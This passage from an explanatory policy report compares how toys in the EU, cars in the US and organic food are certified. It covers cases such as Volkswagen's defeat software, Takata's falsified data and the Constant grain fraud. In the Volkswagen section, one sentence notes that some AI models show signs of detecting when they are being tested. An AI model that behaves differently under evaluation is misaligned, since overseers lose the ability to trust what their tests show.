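The official tests of 2021 are the best support for the trade association's figures, because public authorities have no competitors to discredit and got almost the same result. Which? found a lower failure rate, but all 12 toys it found unsafe carried a CE mark or the British equivalent, UKCA. The six toys with neither mark all passed the safety tests. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion from that, but the mark clearly did not help parents pick out the safe toys.

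The 43% figure exaggerates the problem across the whole market, since inspectors try to choose toys that look suspicious. The Austrian result is more encouraging, but the laboratory did not check for loose parts or accessible batteries, and the sample was only 19 toys. Even if one toy in ten broke the chemical rules, a random sample of that size would have about a 14% chance of containing no toys that did.

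None of these tests compared random samples of branded and unbranded toys, which would be the best way to find out how much it matters who signs the declaration. Toy Industries of Europe's *New EU Safety Gate report* (2026) attributes around 97% of official toy alerts to rogue traders, but that is the industry's own classification.

Still, we would expect this pattern if known brands have more to lose from a false declaration than anonymous sellers do. Both sign the same kind of document, but a declaration is much better evidence of safety when the signer would suffer for lying.

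Established makers may also do more testing. The European Commission found in 2008 that a number of makers already used outside laboratories, partly because retailers asked them to, and that small companies often did so because they had no laboratory of their own. Some toys in ordinary shops have therefore had a third-party test that the law did not require. This makes it harder to attribute their safety to self-certification, although retailers probably ask for tests partly because they too can be sued.

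### What the new regulation changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) keeps the maker responsible for declaring that a toy meets the rules, because the lawmakers reason that the maker knows the product best. It also tries to make these declarations easier to check. The rules on when a toy has to go to a notified body stay almost the same.

The main change is a digital product passport, an online record that replaces the declaration of conformity. Parents and inspectors will be able to open it by scanning a code on the toy, its packaging or its documents. Importers will have to give customs the passport's reference number, and a computer will check that the number and product type match an entry in a central EU registry.

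Customs officers currently check only a limited number of toys, so an automatic check on every declared import would be a big change. But the check would confirm only that a passport exists. The maker supplies the information in it, and a seller willing to post another product's certificate could presumably also fill in a false passport. The Toy Association (2024), an American trade body, objected that the passport would burden responsible companies without stopping illegal toys from being sold through marketplaces.

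The Commission expected a more modest benefit from having the documents online, which would save authorities enough time to do 10–20% more toy inspections than the 25,000 or so they carry out each year. It had expected an increase of only 5% from wider third-party testing.

According to the Council of the EU's *Toy safety*, online marketplaces must also design their websites so that sellers can display the CE mark, safety warnings and a link to the passport. Toys that break the rules will count as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But the marketplaces do not have to vouch for the toys. Toy Industries of Europe wants the law to hold a platform responsible as a last resort when a foreign seller has no accountable business in the EU. This would suit the association's members, but it would also deal with the biggest weakness in the current system,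 because a platform such as Temu, unlike a seller, cannot close its account and reopen under another name.

The regulation also tightens the rules that makers declare they have met. Greens/EFA's *EU must improve toy safety legislation* cites a German federal institute's conclusion that the 2009 directive allowed too much of some toxic and cancer-causing substances. The Commission's evaluation later also found that the rules on them did not protect children enough. The regulation bans endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, and the intentional use of PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, with some exceptions. Makers of digital toys will have to consider risks to children's mental health where appropriate, but the hazards of AI in toys fall under the EU's separate AI Act.

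The new toy safety regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 but generally applies only from 1 August 2030, according to *EU Adopts New Regulation to Strengthen Toy Safety Across Europe*, published by the testing company Eurofins. Until then, makers can keep selling toys that comply with the old directive. Other measures may come sooner. In September 2026, the Commission was considering a major overhaul of import rules to crack down on illegal Chinese products, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

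### The latest alerts

National authorities sent a record 4,671 alerts about dangerous products to Safety Gate in 2025, 13% more than in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026). Toys accounted for 16% of the alerts, behind cosmetics at 36% (Mazzantini, 2026).

This works out at about 750 toy alerts, compared with 592 in 2020 and 438 in 2021. Toys made up 23% of all alerts in 2022, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament backs tighter EU rules for toy safety*, so their share has fallen though their number has risen. As with American recall totals, the increase may only mean that authorities looked harder.

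### Why the comparison with the United States is not a clean experiment

The United States requires outside laboratory tests for most children's toys, and the EU does not. The official totals are a poor way to judge whether those tests make American toys safer. There were 31 toy recalls in the United States in fiscal 2013 and about 750 toy alerts in Europe in 2025, but these figures come from different years and count different things. Safety Gate, the source of the European figure, combines reports from 30 countries and includes cases in which a marketplace only took down a listing. Chemical limits also differ, so a toy can be illegal in Europe and legal in America.

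The difference in testing is also smaller in practice than in law. A company that sells the same doll in both markets must have it tested for American customers, so European children benefit from a test that EU law does not require. Many of the toys in both markets come from China. It supplied 80% of the €6.5 billion of toys that the EU imported in 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Toy safety*, and was the source of the lead paint in the American scandal.

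Comparing each system before and after its reform does not solve the problem, because companies in both markets were already reacting to the same recalls when Congress passed its law in 2008 and the EU adopted its directive in 2009.

A better experiment would be to order the same kinds of unbranded toys from the same marketplaces to addresses in Brussels and Boston, and test them all against one standard. If America's compulsory outside tests deter rogue sellers, fewer of the toys sent to Boston should be unsafe. The Commission's argument implies little difference, and the fact that American officials rarely check low-value parcels supports that prediction. Outside tests might make more difference for small makers with a real address, because they would want to fix a dangerous rattle if a laboratory told them about it.

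## Cars in the United States: makers certify themselves and the regulator tests afterwards

American car companies certify their own vehicles, as European toy makers do, but are far easier to find and punish than anonymous toy sellers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before they go on sale. It tests a small number afterwards, collects reports of faults and oversees recalls of tens of millions of vehicles a year. Cars have become much safer under this system, but there is no good evidence that it works better or worse than Europe's system of approving cars before sale. The worst scandals involved faults that the tests could not reveal and companies that hid or falsified data, and approval before sale has failed to prevent similar cases.

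### What a maker has to do before sale

The system dates from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Each federal safety standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and contain objective criteria, according to GAO's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1986). In the main frontal crash test, for example, a laboratory crashes a car into a fixed barrier at up to 35 miles an hour with belted dummies in the front seats. The forces on each dummy's head and chest must stay below set limits, and the maker can use any design that achieves this.

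The maker needs a reasonable basis for the certification label it puts on each vehicle, but this can be an engineering analysis or a computer simulation instead of a crash test, according to *Federal Regulation of Aftermarket Parts*, a guide from the trade association SEMA. The maker also does not have to design the vehicle so that the official tests will work on it. NHTSA (2020) reaffirmed that position, which has since become important for cars without steering wheels.

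Under the European Union's type approval system, a national authority has to approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A testing organisation designated by the authority carries out the tests or watches the maker do so. The maker then certifies that every car it builds matches the approved type. This system also depends partly on the maker's word, because the authority sees only a few sample vehicles.

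### What stands behind the label

The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US car makers, says the name "self-certification" is misleading because the government also tests cars and makes companies report problems. This objection is reasonable, since the label would be worth little without those checks.

NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the tests work. The agency buys cars from ordinary dealers and sends them to independent laboratories. If a car fails, the maker can examine it, check the instruments and question the laboratory's staff. NHTSA's engineers then decide whether to investigate. If the maker refuses to recall the cars, the agency can hold a public hearing, order a recall and go to court. The test procedures are public, so honest makers can use them to check their own work, but every maker can also see exactly what the test will involve.

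A company that identifies a safety defect, even one that breaks no standard, has five working days to tell NHTSA, and must then notify owners and fix the cars for free. Drivers send the agency about 80,000 complaints a year (NHTSA, 2025), and makers file regular data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims.

Fines for breaking a standard were once small, averaging less than $8,000 between 1969 and the mid-1980s, according to GAO. Congress has since raised the maximum several times, and in 2015 set it at $105 million for a related series of violations. Recalls and lawsuits often cost a company more than that, and an injured driver can generally still sue a company that met the federal standards.

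Public crash ratings give makers a reason to exceed the minimum. NHTSA awards new models up to five stars, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, runs its own, tougher tests. IIHS has found that in a crash on the driver's side, the driver is 70% less likely to die in a car with its top side-crash rating than in one with its lowest.

Ratings can also encourage makers to design for the test. In 2012, IIHS began crashing cars into a barrier at the front corner on the driver's side, and most of the luxury cars it tested first did badly, although all met the federal standards. Makers responded by strengthening their cars. In 2016, IIHS tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Some companies had improved mainly the side that was tested, so IIHS started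 rating the passenger's side too.

### How much NHTSA tests and what it finds

NHTSA's *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics* lists 118 new vehicle tests between April 2024 and March 2025, and 373 tests of equipment such as child seats. Americans buy roughly 16 million new vehicles a year, so there was about one vehicle test for every 135,000 sold.

This makes the testing look weaker than it is, since one test can expose a design fault in every car of the same model. A better measure is the share of designs that the agency tests. According to GAO, about 400 models were on sale in the mid-1980s, and roughly 25 standards applied to each passenger car. That makes about 10,000 combinations of model and standard, and 118 tests would cover about 1% of them.

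The number of tests has not grown in forty years. In the mid-1980s, NHTSA selected 130 vehicles for testing in a typical year. It had also left 13 of its 39 testable standards untested for years, and had never tested three of them, including the one for motorcycle brakes. The Transportation Department replied that it did not need to test every standard and model each year to deter cheating.

According to GAO's figures for 1980–84, about 2% of seat belts failed NHTSA's tests, compared with 11% of hydraulic brake systems, 19% of child seats and 80% of school buses tested for the strength of their body joints. These rates probably overstate the problem across the whole market, because NHTSA chose vehicles partly for their record of complaints, accidents and earlier failures. A failed test also indicated only possible noncompliance, which the agency still had to investigate.

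The Department of Transportation inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in NHTSA’s Training and Guidance Limit Its Ability*, found that NHTSA's compliance office had no documented procedures or training for reviewing laboratories' reports. NHTSA spent $14.8 million on compliance work in fiscal 2024 but requested $8.5 million for 2026. Its total staff fell from 782 in 2025 to 590 in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*.

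Tests still catch some large problems. NHTSA (2023) reports that they led to recalls of 1.2 million Nissans and 257,000 BMWs with substandard rear-view cameras. Between 2022 and early 2025, tests led to recalls of more than 3.5 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. But there were 1,073 recalls in 2024 alone, covering more than 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, so most recalls start with something other than a government test, such as a maker's own discovery or a pattern of complaints.

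Many recalled vehicles are not repaired. The Congressional Research Service (2020) cites a completion rate of 67% for recalls between 2010 and 2014.

The standards have probably saved many lives. Kahane, a NHTSA statistician, estimated in 2015 that the safety technologies they cover had saved about 613,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. That total includes equipment that makers installed before any standard required it. A 1986 book by Crandall and colleagues, which GAO cites, estimated that road deaths would have been about 40% higher without the standards. NHTSA forecasts that a newer rule on automatic emergency braking will prevent at least 360 deaths a year. These estimates concern the equipment, much of which Europe also requires, so they cannot show who should certify it.

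### General Motors: a defect outside the tests

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the power steering and the airbags.

A GM engineer had approved the ignition switch in 2002 although it did not meet the company's own specification. When drivers complained that their cars stalled, GM treated this as an inconvenience instead of a safety defect, and rejected fixes as too expensive. In 2006, the engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so later investigators could not see why newer cars were safer. GM did not begin the recall until February 2014, and it eventually covered 2.6 million cars. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

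A standard crash test takes place with the ignition on, so it could not have revealed this fault. GM had a duty to report the defect but did not, and NHTSA missed the clues. A state trooper had suggested in a report on a fatal Cobalt crash that the switch might have stopped the airbags from working. GM gave NHTSA the report, and the agency overlooked it, according to an inspector general's audit described by Work Truck, a trade magazine. The agency was receiving about 330 complaints a day and set aside about 90% of them at the initial screening.

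The change to the switch became public only after the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in her Cobalt in 2010, sued GM. An engineer working for their lawyer took old and new switches apart and found that they were different. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law then allowed, and the company paid another $900 million to settle a criminal case. NHTSA's investigations have remained slow. The Independent reports that 33 of the 35 investigations sampled in a 2023 audit had missed the agency's own deadlines.

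### Takata: false data from a supplier

Takata, a Japanese company, made airbag inflators for many of the world's largest car makers. The inflators used ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity and then burn too fast. When that happens, the metal canister bursts and sprays fragments at the people in the car. At least 28 people have died this way in the United States, and the recalls there cover about 67 million inflators.

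In January 2017, Takata agreed to plead guilty to fraud for giving car makers false test data over many years. The car makers had certified vehicles that contained Takata's airbag inflators, just as Mattel had sold toys painted with pigment that came with forged papers. Government crash tests did little to expose the defect, because they used new cars and the inflators took years to become dangerous.

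The case also shows that punishment has limits, because a supplier can do more harm than it can pay for. Takata agreed to pay $1 billion, of which $850 million was for car makers and $125 million for injured people, but it declared bankruptcy that June. The car makers had to handle the recalls, and NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Reporting and Notification* requires them to contact owners of unrepaired cars at least once a month when parts are available.

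### Volkswagen: cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel scandal concerned emissions, which American law does not let car makers certify themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to approve each group of engines before sale, although it relies largely on the makers' own tests and repeats only some of them. In Europe, emissions were part of type approval.

Volkswagen got past both systems with software that detected laboratory tests from signs such as speed, steering-wheel position and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Repeating the official test would not have helped, because the software would have detected it again. Some AI models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested.

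Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving ordinary cars on real roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, and admitted to the software in September 2015 only after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. Advance approval had failed to detect the cheating, but regulators were able to force an admission by threatening to withhold it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

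A foreign truck manufacturer also falsified emissions and fuel economy data. NHTSA received a share of the resulting $525 million penalty.

### Whether type approval works better

Simple comparisons of road deaths between countries are a misleading way to judge self-certification. In 2022, about 12.8 people per 100,000 died on the roads in the United States, compared with 4.6 in the EU. But Canada also lets makers certify their own cars, under similar standards, and its rate was about 5. The high American rate therefore probably has less to do with self-certification than with how much and how fast people drive, what they drive, and whether they wear seat belts or drink before driving.

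Flannagan and colleagues made a more careful comparison in 2015, with funding from car makers. They found that cars built to European rules better protected people from serious injury in front and side crashes, while cars built to American rules protected them better in rollovers. These results reflect differences between the standards, and they provide little evidence about whether a government or a maker should certify that a car meets them.

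The scandals do not show that either system is better. European authorities had approved cars with Takata inflators, and a laboratory type-approval test would probably not have revealed the defect in GM's switch. Japan also approves vehicle types in advance, but investigators reported in 2023 that Daihatsu, a subsidiary of Toyota, had cheated on tests for 64 models. In some crash tests, it had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's own sensor. Testing a car from a dealer, as the American regulator does, would have had a better chance of catching this.

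Type approval could still prevent some honest mistakes from reaching the road, which matters because so many recalled cars never get repaired. The best design may combine advance approval with independent tests afterwards. Europe has moved in that direction since the Volkswagen scandal. Since 2020, EU countries have had to test at least one vehicle on the market for every 40,000 new registrations. That is about three times NHTSA's rate, although a "test" does not mean quite the same thing in both places.

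### Driverless cars: certifying the vehicle but not the driver

A company that sells a driverless car in the United States has to certify that the car's brakes, seat belts and other parts meet federal standards. No federal standard yet covers how well the software drives, and there is no settled equivalent of the test that human drivers have to pass.

A new company would need too long to show that its driverless cars are safe by counting deaths. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before its maker could be 95% confident that it was safer than human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate, r, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about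 3, so n is about 275 million. By then, the company would probably have changed the software many times.

Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Researchers at Waymo, a robotaxi company, reported in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. This is strong evidence for the safety of Waymo's cars, but not for the safety of cars running another company's software.

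The crash figures are available because NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The reports still depend on the companies' honesty. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a GM subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, which later fined it $1.5 million. Officials in California had seen video of the crash, which made it hard for Cruise to keep leaving the dragging out.

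Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every applicable standard, and began commercial service with it in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announced an audit the same day. The agency is examining the data Tesla relied on and how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports that Tesla considers the car exempt from rules on manual controls.

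Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, instead applied for an exemption, which lets a maker sell up to 2,500 non-standard vehicles a year for two years with NHTSA's approval. A former acting head of the agency, quoted in *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026), said the Zoox case showed that NHTSA expected companies to apply for exemptions. If Tesla's reading of the rules prevails, a maker could avoid that review by deciding which standards apply to its vehicles. NHTSA can still investigate, but only after passengers are riding in the cars.

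The dispute over controls may soon matter less. In June 2026, the government proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA said in July that the agency would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels.

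Rules on how well automated vehicles drive would fill a bigger gap. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promises the first such safety standards, but they could take years to write. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to write 22 rules. By 2022 it had finished six, all of them late, according to *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog on Mandated Safety Rules*.

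Another proposal is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the places where it will operate. For a robotaxi, this might include simulations of a child running into the road, results from test tracks, and a plan for what the car does when a sensor fails. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make developers prepare one.

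A safety case can address hazards that no standard covers, but the company chooses the arguments and most of the evidence, so a weak case may look convincing to anyone who does not know the system well. A voluntary programme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025 would have required participating companies to hire an independent assessor to review their safety cases. The companies would have paid the assessors, as toy makers pay their laboratories.

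## Organic food: a label checked by certifiers whom the farms pay

Organic food is a useful comparison because outside certifiers check the maker's claim. In the United States, they inspect almost every farm that sells food as organic, although each farm chooses its certifier and pays the fees. Fruit and vegetables with the label contain fewer pesticide residues on average than those without it. The system has done much worse with animal feed, where a few sellers with genuine certificates passed off huge quantities of ordinary grain as organic. Their certifiers did not know where the grain came from.

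### Why organic food needs a label

A laboratory test cannot prove that a carrot is organic, because the word describes how the farmer grew it. A test may find a banned pesticide, but a clean result does not rule out synthetic fertiliser or a pesticide that has since broken down. Organic food is therefore the standard example of a credence good. The US Department of Agriculture acknowledges in *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) that even companies that buy organic ingredients cannot easily verify them.

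Before 1990, no federal law defined "organic." Private groups wrote their own standards and certified farms against them. State laws differed, and some states had none. In those states, a grower could self-certify by writing "organic" on a box of apples, without meeting any particular standard.

Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990 to create one national standard. USDA published the detailed rules ten years later, and they took effect in October 2002. Annual organic sales grew from $3.4 billion in 1997 to more than $63 billion in 2021, and a lot of the food now passes through long international supply chains.

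### Who checks the farms

A farmer who wants to sell organic corn picks one of about 80 USDA-accredited certifiers, most of them private. The farmer submits a plan for growing the corn without genetically modified seed or most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers. The land must have been free of prohibited chemicals for three years. The certifier sends an inspector before granting the certificate and again every year. According to USDA's *Organic Enforcement*, certifiers also investigate suspected violations and can suspend or revoke a certificate. USDA audits the certifiers and can withdraw their accreditation. Worldwide, 47,566 farms and businesses were certified in January 2025, according to Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025).

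Residue tests play only a small part. Each year, a certifier must test samples from at least 5% of the operations it certifies. At that minimum rate, an average farm would be tested once every 20 years. A crop cannot be sold as organic if it contains a prohibited pesticide at more than 5% of the legal limit for ordinary food.

A certifier loses a customer when it revokes a farm's certificate, so it has the same conflict of interest as laboratories that test toys. Even so, USDA reports that nearly 1,000 operations in 55 countries, about 2% of the total, lost their certification in 2022. That figure covers violations of every kind, so it does not measure fraud.

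The smallest sellers can still certify themselves. eCFR's *Exemptions from certification*, the current federal regulation, exempts anyone whose organic sales total $5,000 or less a year. A gardener who sells $3,000 worth of tomatoes at a farmers' market can declare them organic, but must still follow the growing rules and keep records for three years. Shops that resell the tomatoes may not call them "certified organic" or display the USDA seal, according to the certifier CCOF.

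Larger sellers sometimes skip certification too. Of the 327 complaint cases that USDA had open at the end of 2023, 69% involved uncertified businesses making organic claims. Only 12% involved fraud, though fraud cases can be very large.

### How Randy Constant sold ordinary grain as organic

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, had certified organic fields in Missouri and Nebraska. Between 2010 and 2017, he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain, over 90% of it falsely marketed as organic, according to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa. The grain sold for at least $142 million. In 2016, his sales equalled about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the United States.

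Constant bought ordinary grain from other farmers, sprayed some of his certified fields with banned chemicals, and mixed organic and ordinary grain. He told customers it was all organic and came from his own fields. Three Nebraska farmers who supplied him received more than $10 million and knew he was selling the grain as organic.

Checking his certificate would not have exposed him, because it was real. A certificate shows that a farm is approved to grow organic crops, but not how much it has grown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farm has 1,000 certified acres and each yields 100 bushels of corn a year, for a total of 100,000. If the farm sells 300,000 bushels that year, at least 200,000 must have come from somewhere else. But if ten customers buy 30,000 bushels each, each sees a valid certificate and a plausible quantity. To find the fraud, somebody has to add up the farm's sales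 and compare them with its harvest.

Most of Constant's grain went to chickens and cattle, whose meat, milk and eggs were "virtually indistinguishable" from conventional ones, according to The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history*. The animals' owners were often victims too, since they had paid extra for the feed.

Journalists helped to expose Constant. The New Yorker credited The Organic & Non-GMO Report, a trade publication, with reporting on his activities first (Roseboro, 2021, *New Yorker magazine article cites The Organic & Non-GMO Report*). USDA's inspector general and the FBI ran the criminal investigation. Constant pleaded guilty in December 2018, and a judge sentenced him to more than ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit over $120 million. The three farmers received sentences of 3 to 24 months.

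Other cases were similar. USDA reports that a fraud ring based partly in South Dakota sold $71 million of falsely labelled grain and oilseeds between 2012 and 2018. When USDA revoked the business's certificates, the people behind it set up new brokerages, which did not need certification at the time. A toy seller can similarly close one online account and open another. In 2022, prosecutors charged a certified Minnesota farmer with selling more than $46 million of fraudulent organic grain.

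### Imported grain with genuine certificates

In May 2017, The Washington Post reported on three shipments of corn and soybeans that had left the Black Sea region as ordinary crops but were labeled organic by the time they reached the United States. Each weighed between 36 and 46 million pounds. By the time the fraud was discovered, about 21 million pounds of soybeans from one shipment had already gone to buyers, mainly as feed for organic livestock.

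Describing ordinary soybeans as organic on the paperwork roughly doubled the value of the cargo. Organic soybeans sold for $17 to $18 a bushel that June, compared with $8.68 for ordinary ones, according to DTN's *Organic Import Fraud* (2017).

USDA's *Revocation of Certification* (2017) shows how one shipment of 16,250 metric tons got through. Hakan Organics, a Dubai company, imported the soybeans from Ukraine to Turkey in four loads. Ukrainian plant-health certificates recorded that exporters had fumigated the soybeans with aluminium phosphide, which the organic rules prohibit. Beyaz Agro, a related Turkish company, then asked Kiwa-BCS, an accredited certifier, to certify the combined cargo as organic. Beyaz Agro left out the Ukrainian papers and sent another certifier's documents for organic soybeans from Russia.

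Kiwa-BCS issued three certificates on 15 November 2016. The ship had reached the United States three days earlier.

| Who could have stopped the shipment | What they saw | Why the shipment passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian and Turkish plant-health officials | The true origin and the record of fumigation | They were checking for plant health, not organic status |
| Kiwa-BCS | Organic papers for Russian soybeans, and invoices that matched them | The Russian papers covered about 26,000 tons, more than the whole cargo |
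| Officials at US ports | Whatever documents the importer presented | USDA had no reliable system for checking organic papers there |
| American buyers | Genuine certificates from an accredited certifier | The certificates described the soybeans as organic |

The fraud worked because nobody compared the certifier's documents with the plant-health papers. When USDA investigators compared them, they could trace the soybeans to Ukraine. Oregon Tilth, another certifier, acknowledges that verifying certificates would not have stopped all the recent grain frauds.

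The USDA Office of Inspector General's *National Organic Program International Trade Arrangements and Agreements* found in September 2017 that the department could not give reasonable assurance that anyone at ports of entry was reviewing the required organic documents. Port authorities also sometimes fumigated organic produce to kill pests, and USDA had no system to stop the owners from selling it as organic afterwards.

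John Bobbe, the head of a farmers' cooperative, gave USDA the names of suspicious ships in September 2016 and says the agency told him it was "too late to investigate", according to Modern Farmer's *Dirty Feed, Done Dirt Cheap* (2018). Imports of organic corn from Turkey had grown from 15,000 metric tons in 2014 to 399,000 in 2016. Since farmland takes three years to qualify as organic, such a large increase in two years should have prompted questions, even if some of the corn came from already certified farms.

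USDA's organic programme also had a small budget for overseeing the industry. In 2017 it had $9.1 million, or about 2 cents for every $100 of the industry's roughly $47 billion in sales, according to DTN's *Organic Imports Questioned* (2017).

Beyaz Agro admitted that it had exported fumigated Ukrainian soybeans, and lost its certification. Hakan Organics blamed its Turkish partner, but USDA rejected its appeal. USDA's *Administrator's Decision* notes that the two companies had shared a booth at a trade fair, where staff handed out business cards naming the same man as an executive of both.

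The fines available were tiny compared with the potential gain. The cargo was about 600,000 bushels, so at June 2017 prices the organic label added roughly $5 million to its value. USDA's letter to Beyaz Agro listed three violations and warned of civil penalties of $11,000 per violation if the company kept breaking the rules. Three penalties would total $33,000, less than 1% of the added value. Prison is a much stronger deterrent, as Constant's sentence shows, but American prosecutors can reach a farmer in Missouri more easily than a trader in Turkey or Dubai.

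### What closer checks revealed

USDA began examining imports from the Black Sea region more closely in 2018. It compared how much grain farms claimed to have grown with how much their land could produce, a check that buyers of Constant's grain could not make. At least 180 operations there, 60% of the total, lost their certification. The region's share of US organic grain and oilseed imports, by value, fell from 49% in 2016 to 21% in 2018.

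USDA had let an Indian government agency accredit certifiers in India, but ended the arrangement after USDA audits repeatedly found the country's controls inadequate. Farms and businesses then had 18 months to switch to a certifier accredited by USDA itself. The number of certified operations in India fell from 4,023 to 1,471.

USDA treats these declines as signs of how much fraud there had been. Declines of around 60% in both places are hard to explain without a good deal of cheating or carelessness, because honest businesses had good reasons to stay in such a profitable market. Still, some honest businesses probably left because the new checks were too expensive or too much trouble, and some falsely labeled grain may have arrived by other routes. The Indian case also suggests that an outside certifier is no more reliable than the body that supervises it.

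### The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule

Congress ordered tighter controls in 2018, and USDA's Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule has applied in full since 19 March 2024. It makes four main changes:

- Every organic shipment entering the United States needs an electronic import certificate that gives its origin, quantity and type of product.
- More of the businesses between farm and shop need certification, including importers and many brokers and traders.
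- Certifiers have to make unannounced inspections of at least 5% of their operations each year.
- Inspectors must check at every annual visit whether a business bought or grew enough organic goods to account for what it sold, and trace products back to the previous certified business in the supply chain.

The second change matters because organic goods can change hands many times. In USDA's example, corn goes from a certified farm to an uncertified trader, then through uncertified storage and an uncertified broker before it reaches a certified feed supplier. An inspector following the corn back from the henhouse could lose track of it at any of those points.

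The fourth would probably have done the most to stop Constant, since he sold far more organic grain than he grew. It might have done less to stop the Turkish shipment, because the Russian papers covered more soybeans than the ship carried, so the quantities would have shown no shortfall. To detect the fraud, a certifier would have had to contact the Russian supplier or ask for the plant-health certificates. The rule also requires certifiers to share information with one another, which could help, because two of them had certified Beyaz Agro.

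Unannounced inspections could catch a farmer with a prohibited chemical in the shed, but at the minimum rate they would be as rare as residue tests and would reach about 2,400 operations a year.

USDA expected the rule that added these checks to cost businesses between $14 million and $19 million a year. Certifiers have raised their fees, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025). Members of Congress have also complained that businesses are waiting too long for the certification they now need.

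### What USDA found in 2025 and 2026

Jennifer Tucker, who runs USDA's organic programme, told the magazine Farm Progress that "up to 95 percent" of incoming import certificates were valid, and concluded that the agency had largely stopped products from arriving without one. That is progress, because customs data can now show which goods entered as organic and who certified them.

But the figure measures paperwork, and an import certificate can be valid even if the soybeans are not organic, because the certifier who issues it may have received false information. The soybeans from Ukraine had valid certificates of an earlier kind, so a similar count in 2016 would have counted them as successes. USDA would learn more by choosing shipments at random, tracing them back to the field and reporting how many were falsely labeled organic. Its measures of the rule's success were still drafts in August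 2023, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *National Organic Program* (2023).

In cases from 2025, irregularities in the new certificate data led investigators to two importers of Chinese products, according to a 2026 issue of the National Organic Program's *Organic Insider*. Both had sold goods as organic without the required certificates. One, which imported plant extracts and juices, could not show that its products were organic, and its supplier temporarily lost its certification. The other sent its frozen vegetables back out of the country.

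Laboratory tests caught problems that certificates could not reveal. A batch of certified Mexican raspberries tested positive for a banned substance because the grower had sprayed them with equipment that had been used on non-organic onions and not properly cleaned. Another 2026 issue of the National Organic Program's *Organic Insider* reports that officials at the port of Long Beach blocked two shipments of pea protein totaling more than 21 tons. One lacked a valid import certificate and a certified importer, and the other failed a residue test.

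USDA also received 755 complaints in 2025, up from 732 in 2023. As with recalls, the increase could mean more cheating or just more people reporting it.

### A way of farming, not a promise of safety

The organic label certifies a process, which is harder to verify than an outcome such as a crash test result. Another laboratory can repeat a crash test, but an organic inspector has to judge a whole year of farming from a short visit and the farmer's own records. Certifying the process does let the label cover things that matter to buyers but leave no trace in the food, such as how farmers treat their animals. The FDA later faced a similar problem when it tried certifying how software companies work.

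A farm can also follow every organic rule without producing safer food. The 1990 Act was meant to set a consistent standard and make trade easier, and USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service, not a food safety agency, runs the organic programme. Organic farmers may use some pesticides, and organic spinach can carry dangerous bacteria.

Some of Constant's partners argued that nobody had been hurt, according to Modern Farmer's *The Inside Story of One of the Biggest Organic Farm Scams* (2020). They may have been right about health, but customers paid extra for something they did not get, and honest farmers had to compete with grain that was much cheaper to grow.

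Despite the frauds, tests of fruit and vegetables suggest that the label reflects a real difference. Smith-Spangler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed earlier studies in 2012 and found detectable pesticide residues in 7% of organic samples and 38% of conventional ones. The two kinds differed little in how often they exceeded legal safety limits, and the researchers found no strong evidence that organic food was more nutritious.

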